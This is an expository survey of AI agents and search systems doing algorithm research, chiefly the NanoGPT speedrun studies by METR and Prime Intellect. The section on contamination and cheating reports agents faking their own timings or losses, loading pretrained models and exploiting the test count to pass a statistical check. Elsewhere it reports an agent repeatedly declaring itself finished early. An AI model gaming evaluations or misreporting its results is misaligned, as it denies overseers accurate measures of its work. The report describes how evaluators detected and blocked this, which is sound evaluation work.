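The kernel is 14% faster on the B200, or takes 12% less time. Yuksekgonul and colleagues claim an improvement of more than 15% on every type of chip, which is too high for the B200. The kernel beat the best human entry on all four chips, although the search timed candidates only on the H100. A run costs about $500.

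The human baseline is weaker than Google's production code. On the H100, the second-best human entry took 2,368 microseconds and the fifth-best 4,233, so only one contestant had come close to a good solution. According to the contest's organisers, TTT-Discover uses a strategy similar to that of the best human entries but carries it out better. It merges small operations to reduce memory traffic and uses NVIDIA's own library for the large multiplication. Its kernel does not do exactly the same computation as before because it uses 16-bit numbers, which the contest allowed but the organisers warned could cause numerical instability in full workloads.

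In a second contest, on the attention code that the company DeepSeek uses to run its models, TTT-Discover did not beat the best human entry. On three AMD machines, its kernels took 1,669, 1,706 and 1,671 microseconds, compared with 1,654, 1,689 and 1,669 for the human entry. The differences are within measurement error. The search timed candidates on NVIDIA chips because too few AMD chips were available, which may have hurt its results.

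Two papers from October 2026 report improvements on TTT-Discover. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains a small model to guide the search and reports an H100 kernel that runs in 1,129 microseconds. The paper claims an 11% gain over TTT-Discover's kernel, which took 1,262 microseconds on the same set-up. That kernel's published time was 1,161 microseconds, so a change of software altered the result by 9%, nearly as much as the claimed gain. The paper also left out two leading contest entries that used custom code in another language. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) keeps the model's weights fixed and evolves an external memory instead. On all five tasks tested, this gave better results than training the weights, and with an 8-billion-weight model it cut the running time, excluding evaluation, by about half. Training the model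 during the search may therefore be unnecessary.

### Comparisons with simple sampling

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested two methods that fit in a single file of code, whereas most papers on code evolution compare a new system with earlier, equally elaborate ones. Independent sampling generates many programs with a language model, runs them all and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates programs in batches, and the prompt for each later batch includes a random selection of the programs that ran without errors. Both methods use the programs' scores only to choose the best one at the end.

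The main comparison was between the simple methods and ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to the non-public AlphaEvolve. In the machine-learning contests, the comparison was with AIDE, a code-evolution system built for such contests. All methods within a comparison had the same budget. The table counts the problems on which each simple method matched or beat the elaborate one.

| Problems | Opponent | Budget per problem | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
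|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical bounds | ShinkaEvolve | $20 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten machine-learning contests | AIDE | 24 hours on one GPU | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ten optimisation contests | ShinkaEvolve | 50 programs | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The search space mattered more than the search method. On one of the mathematical problems, where lower scores are better, every method reached 0.3521, compared with 0.3523 before AlphaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to let the programs search a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the first. This agrees with the results for image networks, where random search did well in spaces that people had prepared carefully. Hints in the prompt also mattered. On packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with its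 usual expert advice, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

The researchers also had the systems design ways of combining several language model calls to answer contest mathematics questions. The selected designs scored more than 10 points lower on the test questions than during the search, because each search had picked designs that scored well by chance on a small set of questions. A simple majority vote over several answers did better than any of the searched designs. Retesting the most promising designs on more questions fixed much of the problem.

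These results have limits. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per mathematical problem, and none of their tasks involved making large models cheaper to train. On the kissing number problem (how many equal spheres can touch a central one), AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, while both simple methods found 438 and ShinkaEvolve found 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, but better search might also have contributed to a gap this big.

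Novikov and colleagues had tested their system on the same problem and found that it did worse when it always started from the original program instead of building on earlier ones. Sequential sampling also builds on earlier programs, so the two studies are compatible. They suggest that working in several rounds helps on some problems, while elaborate rules for choosing programs add little. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' results also support this. On a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, the best of 25,600 independent attempts by gpt-oss-120b was slightly better than AlphaEvolve's published record. OpenEvolve, an open copy of AlphaEvolve, did worse with the same number of attempts, though its long prompts cut many replies short. On two other problems in that study, OpenEvolve did better than independent sampling.

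Developers continue to add machinery all the same. *AdaEvolve* adjusts the balance between exploring new ideas and refining old ones during the search, and reports beating open-source systems across 185 problems. It sets the chance of exploring to

0.1 + 0.6 / (1 + √G)

where G is a running average of the squared relative improvements (the formula leaves out a tiny constant). If every step improved the best program by 10%, G would settle at 0.01 and the chance would fall only from 70% to about 65%. This part of the system can therefore make little difference, and any gain probably comes from other parts, such as having a language model suggest a new approach when progress stalls. *AdaEvolve* highlights a score of 2.636 on packing 26 circles, where sequential sampling reached 2.6359 for $20.

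### Why some models search better than others

If the search procedure matters so little, the choice of language model should matter more. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same evolutionary loop with 15 language models on eight tasks, including route planning, finding equations that fit data, and packing items into bins. Each run had 30 rounds of ten proposals, and each model attempted each task twice from the same starting population.

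Models that gave better answers without search usually reached higher final scores, but models with nearly equal starting ability often ended with very different ones. The best predictor of final score was how often a model improved on the best solution so far, which explained about twice as much of the variation as starting ability did. Successful models made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of the space of solutions. Weaker models moved between distant regions and occasionally made a large improvement, then stalled for a long time. The novelty of a model's proposals did not predict its final score.

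Part of this finding is nearly circular, because a run that keeps beating its own record will tend to end with a high score. The researchers have some independent support, because when they mixed models within a run to change how often it refined good solutions, the results changed as they had predicted. Most of the models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, were old by 2026, and newer ones may search differently.

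Making many small edits to a working program works well for kernels, which can get faster this way. It works less well for learning algorithms if the best ones are very different from existing designs. The search for Lion has the same weakness.

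## Autonomous agents on the NanoGPT speedrun and similar tasks

An autonomous agent chooses its own experiments, launches them, reads the results and continues for days, whereas a code-evolution system prompts its language model for one edit at a time inside a fixed loop. To measure what such an agent adds, researchers need a task that skilled people have already worked hard on, with a public record of their results, and several groups have chosen the NanoGPT speedrun.

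In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants compete to train a model with 124 million weights on FineWeb, a collection of web text, to a validation loss of 3.28 in the shortest time on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. They may change the architecture, optimizer, schedules and low-level code, and the code for every record is public.

### Sources of the 31-fold speed-up

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. In April 2026 a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reviewed the code for each record with the help of a coding agent and sorted the records by where their ideas came from.

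| Origin | Meaning | Example | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | Applies a published technique or library directly | Switching to the FlashAttention 3 library | 6.7 times |
| Adapted | Changes existing work significantly | Skip connections in the pattern of an older image network | 3.0 times |
| Invented | The core idea began in the contest | Muon | 1.6 times |

The three factors multiply to about 32, which matches the 31-fold total apart from rounding. Muon alone made training 1.26 times as fast, so the other inventions account for a factor of only about 1.3. Simple changes also produced most of the speedup. METR rated each idea for depth, and the shallow and moderate ones account for a factor of 21, which leaves about 1.5 for the deeper ones. One record cut the time by 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool.

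Inventions became more common once the known techniques ran out. Only one of the first 20 records counts as an invention, compared with a third of those since January 2025. The labels depend on one researcher's judgement, and the distinction between adapting and inventing is loose. For example, METR counts Bigram Hash Embedding as an invention, although it combines a 2017 idea with newer ones from DeepSeek.

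Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a human. All four agents were specialised systems built by small teams for research. Hiverge improved communication between the GPUs, Locus merged part of the loss calculation into one kernel, and Aster made kernels use memory better. Station raised the lowest learning rate and started training on short sequences. *Aster* (2026) reports gains of 1.3% for Hiverge, 0.9% for Locus and 1.6% for Aster, which needed only eight rounds of edits to go from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds.

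METR rates none of the four agent records as deep, but recent human records are mostly small too. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists 29 gains as the record fell from 214 to 132 seconds, with a median of 1.2%. Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the program's settings, a bug that people had missed for months. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. Nobody published how many attempts failed before these four, how much compute the agents used, or how closely people directed them.

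### Autoresearch

Karpathy's autoresearch, the experiment with about 700 changes, uses a smaller program and a simpler procedure. The agent can edit one file of about 630 lines. It makes a change, trains a small language model for a fixed time, checks a single score and decides what to try next. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that Karpathy applied the 20 successful changes to a larger model and trained it 11% faster, an average gain of about half a percent for each of the 20.

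Karpathy had tuned his GPT-2 set-up by hand for months, yet a single night's search found small adjustments he had overlooked, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. Some of these interacted, which makes them hard to find by changing one setting at a time. His 11% gain, however, is measured against his own starting code. A more informative baseline would be 700 random changes to the same settings, with the best ones retested.

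Critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered automated machine learning. He replied that the old neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because a language model writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet. An agent does have a larger search space. The NASNet cells allowed 13 operations, while an agent can rewrite the data loading, the schedule and the optimizer in one afternoon. But the search for Lion also covered whole programs, and it found a better structure than AdamW's on its proxy task without access to the literature. An agent's main advantage is that it starts from published work, which is also why many of its improvements are already known.

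Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, told his followers that autoresearch had improved a model on company data by 19% in 37 overnight experiments. People outside Shopify can't tell how well the model had been tuned before that.

*AutoScientists* used the same kind of task, with five-minute runs on one H100, and had three teams of agents work at once on the architecture, the schedule and the optimizer. The score was bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. *AutoScientists* lists seven improvements, including changes to the order of query and key normalisation, the starting weights and the final learning rate. One of them recalibrates the starting program's score to allow for noise, so at most six change the training itself. Most of the others are settings that a person could also have swept.

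### The May 2026 optimizer experiment

A newer track of the speedrun fixes the model and data and allows changes only to the optimizer, the starting weights and related settings. The winner reaches the target loss in the fewest steps, however long each step takes. Prime Intellect gave this task to Codex and Claude Code in a two-week, four-phase experiment in May 2026.

| Phase | Codex | Claude Code |
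|---|---|---|
| First run, separate searches | 3,296 steps | 3,100 steps |
| Every idea must pass a novelty check | No improvement | No improvement |
| Continuation with both agents' earlier notes | 3,037 | 3,040 |
| Second continuation | 2,950 | 2,930 |

The human record at the time was 2,990. After the first run the agents exchanged notes, and Codex improved to 3,205.

Most of the winning techniques came from other contestants. Claude Code's best program combined Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a contributor had posted publicly, with SOAP, a published matrix method. Claude Code found Contra-Muon only because it had stopped working and looked at new submissions again when the staff restarted it. Neither agent reliably checked for new submissions during a run. Codex took about 74 hours to move from NorMuon, which normalises the rows of an update after Muon's main step, to MuonEq, which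 normalises before it.

Neither agent could beat the baseline when the rules excluded known ideas. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether language models can invent optimizers, but some of the novel ideas may have failed because the agents tested them badly. Prime Intellect saw the agents try a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate. It cites SOAP-like methods in the first run as an example of a promising direction dropped too early, and SOAP later became part of both agents' best programs.

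The agents also kept adding components and rarely removed any. Only about 5% of the runs tested whether the program would do as well without one. In Claude Code's last phase, a thorough round of removals and retuning saved about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human record. The staff also contributed to that lead, intervening about 100 times over the two weeks. Most interventions were progress checks, but some stopped rule-breaking or moved an agent off a method it was stuck on. Claude Code needed prompting because it kept declaring itself finished, and it sat idle for about 22 hours of the first run.

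### Eighteen models without the internet

Prime Intellect suspected that reading other people's submissions had made the agents less inventive. In August 2026 it ran the optimizer track again with no internet access, 18 models and 153 runs, each on eight H200 GPUs. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* scores each model by

share of gap closed = (3,290 − steps) / (3,290 − 2,600)

where 3,290 is the tuned baseline the agents started from and 2,600 is a human record claim that the organisers had not yet accepted. The table gives a selection of the models. Fable and Opus are Anthropic's, Kimi K3 is Moonshot AI's, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

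| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 81.7% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8.1% |

Two runs of the same model typically ended 54 steps apart after 24 hours, or 8% of the gap. The 35-step difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point is therefore weak evidence that one is better, as is the final order of Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Prime Intellect also started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one, so the figures are for a good run rather than a typical one. Fable 5's final lead of nearly 200 steps is too large to be luck, though Fable 5 also ran three times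 as long as Opus 5.

Fable 5 got much further than the agents had in May, without internet access and with at most about 1,700 GPU-hours for its best run, compared with 14,000 for the two agents in May. Its test was also stricter, because the baseline that the contest accepts at 3,250 steps passes Prime Intellect's check only at 3,290. In those three months, however, the best human claim had fallen from 2,990 steps to 2,600.

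None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models found the same ingredients, all of which resemble published ones: better scaling of gradients, limits on the size of weights and updates, learning rates that stay high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training. Removing internet access made the agents only slightly more creative. Prime Intellect could not tell whether the lack of new ideas comes from the models or from this particular contest.

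The models differed most in how they handled noise. A record counted only if the average loss of eight training runs on fixed seeds was below 3.27859, a threshold that luck alone would pass about once in a thousand tries. This implies that the loss of a single training run varies by about 0.0013. The noise estimate in the instructions was slightly too high, and in 62 of about 100 agent runs, the agent measured the noise itself. Most of the best results came from these runs. In 42 of the 62, the agent also noticed that the same program with the same seed gives slightly different losses, because GPU arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so comparing two programs on the same seed detects smaller gains for the same compute.

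Weaker models abandoned whole families of methods after one bad seed, or mistook their own bugs for evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5, from xAI, twice discarded a useful form of normalisation this way. Stronger models retested old failures after the rest of the program had changed. Kimi K3 deleted two components that had produced its previous record, because a new normalisation had made them useless. Once Fable 5 could find no more gains by changing single settings, it tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together.

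Some models also ran small simulations before using the GPUs. Kimi K3 searched for better constants for the formula Muon applies repeatedly, because the usual ones leave an update's singular values between about 0.7 and 1.1 instead of exactly 1. In a simulation with precise arithmetic, the new constants brought them within 0.1% of 1. In training, the loss was 0.002 higher than with the usual constants. Two single runs can differ by that much through chance, but the new constants clearly did not help much. *Prime Agent* (2026), which describes the software Kimi K3 was using, counts such side experiments across 18 runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro created about six times as many per training run in that software as it did under Claude Code.

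Agents did much worse on benchmarks that replay the contest's history. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* has 19 tasks, in each of which an agent gets the code for one record and must reproduce the next, with or without hints. Models from early 2025 struggled to do this. In *NanoGPT-Bench*, from the company Intology, agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100s and no internet, and recovered 9.3% of the progress that people had made in five months. They spent most of their compute on tuning settings, and often reasoned about a new algorithm without implementing it. The newest models in Prime Intellect's test might do better, but the two percentages measure different things, because *NanoGPT-Bench* covers the whole training program and the optimizer track excludes most of it.

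### The expenditure horizon

Step counts and percentages leave out what the agents' work costs. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that includes it. Let H(B) be the improvement that B dollars of human work would buy, and A(B) the improvement from spending B dollars on an agent, including its experiments. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two are equal:

A(B) = H(B)

Agents are more cost-effective than people only below that budget. The definition assumes that agents run out of improvements sooner than people do, as they have in other benchmarks that compare the two. METR based it partly on its apple-picking model, in which agents can reach only the easier improvements. If agents did not fall behind at large budgets, the horizon would not exist.

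For the human side of the comparison, METR estimated how much work a 1% speed-up takes:

1. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. These had taken about 142 hours and given 9.8% in total, or roughly 14 hours per 1%.
2. A language model read the code and discussion of every record and estimated the hours behind each. The result was 10 hours per 1%.
3. On the six records from the interviews, the model's estimates were too low by a factor of 1.58. Correcting for this gives about 16 hours per 1%.
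4. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

The six records varied widely, from one that took five hours and gave a 1.3% improvement to another that took 16 hours and gave 0.3%. The figure also omits general thinking and discussion, which one of the two contributors put at about 500 hours over a year. Spread over that person's 18 records, this comes to 28 hours each, more than the average time counted. The total time per human improvement could therefore be about twice as high, which would make the agents compare better with humans. Compute matters less for the human contributors, who each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records.

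METR then started six models from record 78, which takes 85.56 seconds. Each had 32 GPUs and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress only because they kept the luckiest of many noisy scores. When METR reran their final programs, they were no faster than the starting one. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best with a speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 reached about 1%. At the assumed rate, people would have gained 4% for $10,000.

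The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If human work costs 40% of what METR assumes, Opus 4.8's horizon shrinks by a factor of 27 and the two models swap places in the ranking. METR's argument that the ranking holds when the assumed cost changes is therefore only roughly right. The $14,400 figure is above the planned budget for a run, so it is presumably an extrapolation. The dollar amounts are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates, and the finding that two models made no progress is more reliable.

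Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its set-up wasted many of them. A more efficient set-up would make the agents cheaper without changing the horizon much. If Opus 4.8 can find only a 1.5% improvement at any price, its horizon could not exceed 1.5 × $2,500, or $3,750, even if it worked for free. But cheaper agents would save a laboratory more money. METR calls this the cost saving and measures it at the budget where another dollar buys as much from a person as from the agent, which is where a sensible laboratory would switch from the agent to people.

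METR also asked the speedrun's maintainer which of the agents' changes the contest would accept. The maintainer would accept about 70% of them, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, leaving speed-ups of perhaps 0.9% and 0.5%. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data, which the model came up with by measuring how long each part of a training step took. Opus 4.8's best change gave more of the schedule to the final stage of training, which uses longer texts, and saved about 60 steps.

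The maintainer rejected brittle changes, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of the target. Many of the accepted changes adjusted settings in ways that would help little on other models. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly different combinations of the same few settings. The agents worked alone in these tests, and METR did not measure how much they speed up a person working with them.

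### Starting code and Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up

METR estimates that the human effort needed for each 1% speedup depends heavily on the starting point. Up to about record 19, people spent roughly $50,000 worth of time and made training about 14 times as fast, at around $200 per 1%. The later records took another $200,000 worth of time and sped up training by another factor of about 2.3, at $2,500 per 1%. Early contributors could copy techniques that other researchers had developed, and METR did not count the work of developing them. METR estimates that an invented change takes about eight times as much effort per 1% as an imported one.

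Anthropic has reported a 52-fold speed-up on its own task, in which a Claude model has to make a training program run faster. This result measures something different from a 1.5% gain on the speedrun, because Anthropic's task trains a model on a CPU node and starts from a program that no community had spent two years optimising. The agent can therefore make large gains with standard techniques, as people did in the first months of the speedrun. A 52-fold speed-up takes about 400 successive gains of 1%, which would be worth about $80,000 of human work at the speedrun's early rate and about $1 million at its later rate. Neither figure really applies to a different program, but the gap between them shows why nobody can judge such a speed-up without knowing how good the starting code was.

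The task is still useful for comparing successive models on the same code. It can also show that an agent would save an ordinary engineering team a lot of work, since most training programs are closer to Anthropic's starting point than to a speedrun record. It is much weaker evidence of whether an agent can improve code that experts have already tuned heavily, as in a leading laboratory. METR has the same concern about most AI research benchmarks, many of which have no human baseline, or one based on only 8 or 40 hours of work.

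### Contamination, cheating and scale

Language models may have read about the speedrun during training. METR first started its agents from record 12, set in November 2024, but discarded those runs as evidence after finding that the models knew about later records. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one from two records later. GPT-5.5 never mentioned remembering anything, but three of its changes closely resembled later records. Starting from record 78 avoided the problem, as far as METR could tell. Five of the six models had training data that ended before that record, and when METR asked all six about later records, none knew any.

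An agent that starts from the latest record still has knowledge of the wider literature. This also matters for Prime Intellect's August test, because the models' training data ended at different dates. A newer model may have been trained on more papers about optimizers, so some of Fable 5's lead could come from memory. Such knowledge makes an agent look better when it starts from an early record. Starting from a late record can make it look worse, because other agents may have already made the easy improvements. Record 78 included changes from Station and three other agents, so some of the improvements that agents find easily were no longer available.

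A developer could also train a model on the contest itself. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes doing this with reinforcement learning that rewards reaching a low loss quickly. The agent learned to add a custom kernel, compilation and learning-rate warm-up to its program, all of which are sensible and standard. An agent trained like this would do well on the speedrun without necessarily being better at other research. OpenAI and Anthropic have not said whether they train their models on the speedrun.

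Agents sometimes cheat. After early agents tried to report their own times, make up the loss or load an already trained model, METR moved the timer and the loss calculation into files the agents could not edit and added a check that the model was untrained at the start. Prime Intellect fixed the seeds because earlier agents had exploited the number of test runs to pass the statistical check. In August, its automated monitor found no cheating in hundreds of reports.

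Published records also leave out failed attempts, by both people and agents. One contributor told METR that he or she had tried about 30 ideas over three days at Christmas, and only one, a new attention method, worked, giving a 3.1% improvement. The companies behind the four agent records may have had similar success rates or far worse ones. Prime Intellect released the logs of its runs, and METR reported the results of models that achieved nothing, so their studies are better evidence of what an agent typically does.

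The last problem is scale, since a model with 124 million weights is tiny by current standards. Muon transferred from the speedrun to models with hundreds of billions of weights, so small contests can produce useful ideas. METR expects such transfer mainly from changes whose benefit grows with model size. An attention window chosen to save half a second in a 90-second run has no obvious use elsewhere, and agents have mostly found changes of that kind. Karpathy accepts that the code of a leading model is far more complex than his 630 lines, but calls the rest "just engineering". He plans for agents to tune small models and promote the best ideas to larger ones. Developers would still need to check each promising idea at a larger size, where a single test can cost millions of dollars in compute.

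### Results from autumn 2026

Agents have since done well on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into one that follows instructions and solves problems. Most post-training recipes are public, so there is more to gain from combining known methods. *Athanor* (2026) describes a team of four agents that worked for 104 hours on Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion weights, using public data. The work cost about $12,000 in GPU time and language-model use.

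| Model | Six target tasks | Held-out versions of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base before training | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| After the agents' post-training | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Developer's own post-trained release | 66.5 | 47.9 |

Matching a professional team's release for $12,000 is a strong result, and the held-out tasks make it unlikely that the agents only fitted the target scores. The comparison still favours the agents somewhat, because they worked towards six tasks while the developer was building a general assistant. According to *Athanor*, the agents succeeded by combining known methods and fixing problems they found through their own measurements.

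By October the speedrun record was 39.9 seconds, less than half the time that METR's agents had started from in March. On 28 October, Brunborg announced a time of 6.7 seconds. His program retrieves hints about short sequences of tokens, called n-grams, and gives them to the network as it trains. He describes the improvement as larger than all the others since the start of 2025 combined. The times in his list support this, since the earlier changes had together made the record about five times as fast, and his made it six times as fast.

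A jump like this is a problem for the expenditure horizon, which assumes steady returns to human work. At METR's rate, a sixfold speed-up would take about 180 gains of 1%, or $450,000 of labour, but one contributor got it from a single idea. Agents that had spent $10,000 each on window sizes and schedules did not come close to that speed-up. The idea may also be of little use outside the contest. A large language model trains long enough to learn which short sequences are common, so hints about them should help it less than they help a small model that has to reach a modest target in a few seconds.

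## What small yields imply about undiscovered algorithms

METR's agents spent up to $10,000 each on the speedrun and gained at most about 1.5%. The contest's record in July 2026 was faster than any program the agents had produced, so they had missed some improvements. A small yield is therefore weak evidence about how many algorithmic improvements remain undiscovered, unless one also knows why the yield was small.

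### Four explanations of a small yield

A search can return little because few good ideas remain, because the searcher is too weak to find them, because the search space excludes them, or because the proxy task scores them poorly. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing one part of a search and keeping the rest fixed.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
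| Few ideas remain | Give several very different searchers, including people, more to spend | All of them slow down and find the same ideas |
| The searcher is weak | Run a stronger searcher with the same space, starting point and budget | It finds improvements that the first one missed |
| The space excludes good ideas | Widen the space and keep the searcher and budget | The yield rises |
| The proxy task hides good ideas | Retrain a random sample of rejected candidates at full size | Some of them beat the winner |

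Researchers have run some of these experiments, mostly for other reasons. In METR's tests, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no real gains, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found small ones from the same program with the same budget, so the two older models were weak searchers. Gideoni and colleagues got a far larger gain on a mathematical problem when they let the same methods search a wider class of functions, so the first version of the problem had excluded the better solutions.

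Hardly anyone retests rejected candidates at full size, because it takes many training runs. The Lion search retested programs on larger tasks, but only those that had done well on the proxy. Such retests remove false winners but can't recover a good idea that scored badly on the proxy.

Several of these losses can occur in one search, and they multiply:

ideas found = N × s × q × p

where N is the number of good ideas, s the share of them inside the search space, q the share of those that the searcher tries, and p the share of those that score well enough on the proxy to survive. If s, q and p are each one half, a search that returns five ideas has drawn on a stock of 40. If each is 0.9, the stock is about seven.

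### The apple-picking model

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) treats improvements as apples on a tree. People can reach all of them but pick slowly, while agents pick faster for the same money but can reach only the lower share L.

Let x_H and x_A be the money spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which they find ideas. Each searcher finds ideas in proportion to the number still within its reach, so the stock shrinks exponentially:

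share remaining = L·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − L)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term covers the ideas that both can reach, and the second covers those that only people can reach.

Suppose that L is 0.3 and that agents work ten times as fast per dollar. Measure spending in units of 1/r_H, the amount of human work that finds 63% of all the ideas. At the start, a little money spent on agents finds three times as many ideas as the same money spent on people, because agents are ten times as fast over 30% of the tree. Their advantage shrinks as they empty the lower branches. A sensible laboratory switches to people when the next dollar buys the same from both:

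L·r_A·e^(−r_A·x_A) = r_H·(L·e^(−r_A·x_A) + 1 − L)

Rearranging gives

e^(r_A·x_A) = L·(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − L)·r_H) = 2.7 / 0.7 ≈ 3.86

so x_A is 0.135 units. By then the agents have found 0.3 × (1 − 1/3.86), or 22%, of all the ideas. People would have needed 0.25 units to find as many, so using agents first saves about 0.12 units.

The next table shows what happens if the laboratory spends the whole budget on one or the other.

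| Spending (units) | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12% | 5% |
| 0.135 | 22% | 13% |
| 0.34 | 29% | 29% |
| 1 | 30% | 63% |
| 2 | 30% | 86% |

People overtake the agents at about 0.34 units, the expenditure horizon in this example. The agents can never pass 30%, whatever the budget. Running the same agent twice doesn't double its yield either, because the first run has already found most of the easy discoveries.

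The model therefore predicts that progress will jump when a new agent arrives and then return to its old pace, because human work removes the same proportion of the remaining ideas per dollar whether or not agents have searched first. If a later agent can reach 40% of the tree, it opens up another tenth and then stalls as well. Older economic models of AI research instead predict a lasting acceleration, because they assume AI speeds up researchers or replaces them entirely.

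An agent will look less productive on heavily tuned code than on fresh code, even though it can find the same share of the remaining ideas. If people have already spent one unit, 37% of the ideas remain and agents can find at most 11% of the original stock, compared with 30% from scratch.

Nobody can measure L separately from the agents' results, because an idea counts as low on the tree only if agents can find it. Cunningham and Shetty also assume that finding one idea doesn't affect the chance of finding another, but Muon, for example, led to a series of variants. Their model leaves out both the compute that experiments need and AI that helps people find ideas.

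Its main prediction fits most current data. METR (2026) expects agents' returns to flatten faster than people's on most tasks today, though it notes that this could change. The prediction fits the speedrun less well. METR reports that the newer models' gains there kept growing roughly with the logarithm of spending into the thousands of dollars. Because a logarithm has no upper limit, a $10,000 run can't show whether those agents were close to their limit.

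### What a plateau reveals

Suppose an agent stops improving after finding 30 ideas. The tree it is searching could hold 100 ideas, of which it can reach 30%, or 1,000, of which it can reach 3%. Its improvement curve would be the same in both cases, because the curve depends only on the 30 ideas within reach and how fast the agent finds them. A plateau therefore shows how many ideas the searcher can reach, which is only a lower limit on the total.

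We could tell the two cases apart by people's progress, since for a tenth of a unit of spending they would find about 10 ideas on the small tree and 95 on the large one. In the speedrun, METR found that a 1% speed-up took people about as much work when training took three minutes as when it took one and a half. If they had been close to a floor, each further 1% should have taken more work than the last.

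This is some evidence against the idea that the speedrun was nearly exhausted, but the effort figures are rough. The two contributors METR interviewed said that the remaining ideas were thinning out, but that better tools and intuition had made up for it. METR doubts that the effort required would stay constant over a wider range. There are also limits to what human researchers can find, so even a plateau in their progress would not show that no improvements were left.

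### Estimating the stock from overlap

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic can apply to ideas. Suppose that two searchers each find 10 ideas and have 8 in common. The second searcher found 8 of the first one's 10, so it seems to find about 80% of what there is. If its own 10 ideas are 80% of the total, the total is

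10 × 10 / 8 = 12.5

The two searchers have together found 12 different ideas, so almost none are left to find. If they had found only 2 ideas in common, the estimated total would be 50.

The method assumes that the searchers work independently and that every idea is equally easy to find. Language models violate both assumptions because they learn from much the same literature. Suppose there are 100 ideas, 12 of which are in published papers. If two models each find 10 of the published ideas and nothing else, they will share about 8, and the formula will estimate that only about 12 ideas exist, missing the other 88.

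Prime Intellect's August test probably shows this effect. Nearly all the models found the same ingredients, so an estimate based on overlap would suggest that they had found almost everything. Yet the best claimed human result, though unconfirmed, was well ahead of theirs.

Noise causes the opposite error. Suppose each searcher reports 10 ideas, of which five are real and five scored well by luck, and the two searchers share four of the real ones. The real ideas alone give an estimate of 5 × 5 / 4, or about 6. The searchers rarely share a lucky idea, so applying the formula to all 10 gives 10 × 10 / 4, or 25. It is therefore better to retest every idea with fresh seeds before using the method.

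METR's lists of what Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 changed allow a small real test. Both agents started from the same program, and METR lists five main changes for each. The only similar pair is that both agents kept training beyond the planned end of the schedule. The estimate is 25 ideas if that pair counts as a match, but has no upper limit if it counts as two different ideas, because then there is no overlap. These numbers are too small for a reliable estimate, and two of the 10 changes were brittle tricks that the contest's maintainer would reject. Still, the small overlap suggests that neither agent had exhausted what agents of that generation could reach. Merging the two sets of changes and timing the result would test this directly.

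### Muon and the search for Lion

The large search that produced Lion, published in 2023, could not have found Muon, a good optimizer, however long it ran, because matrix multiplication was not among the search's operations. Lion's small and unreliable lead over AdamW therefore did not show that few better optimizers remained to be found.

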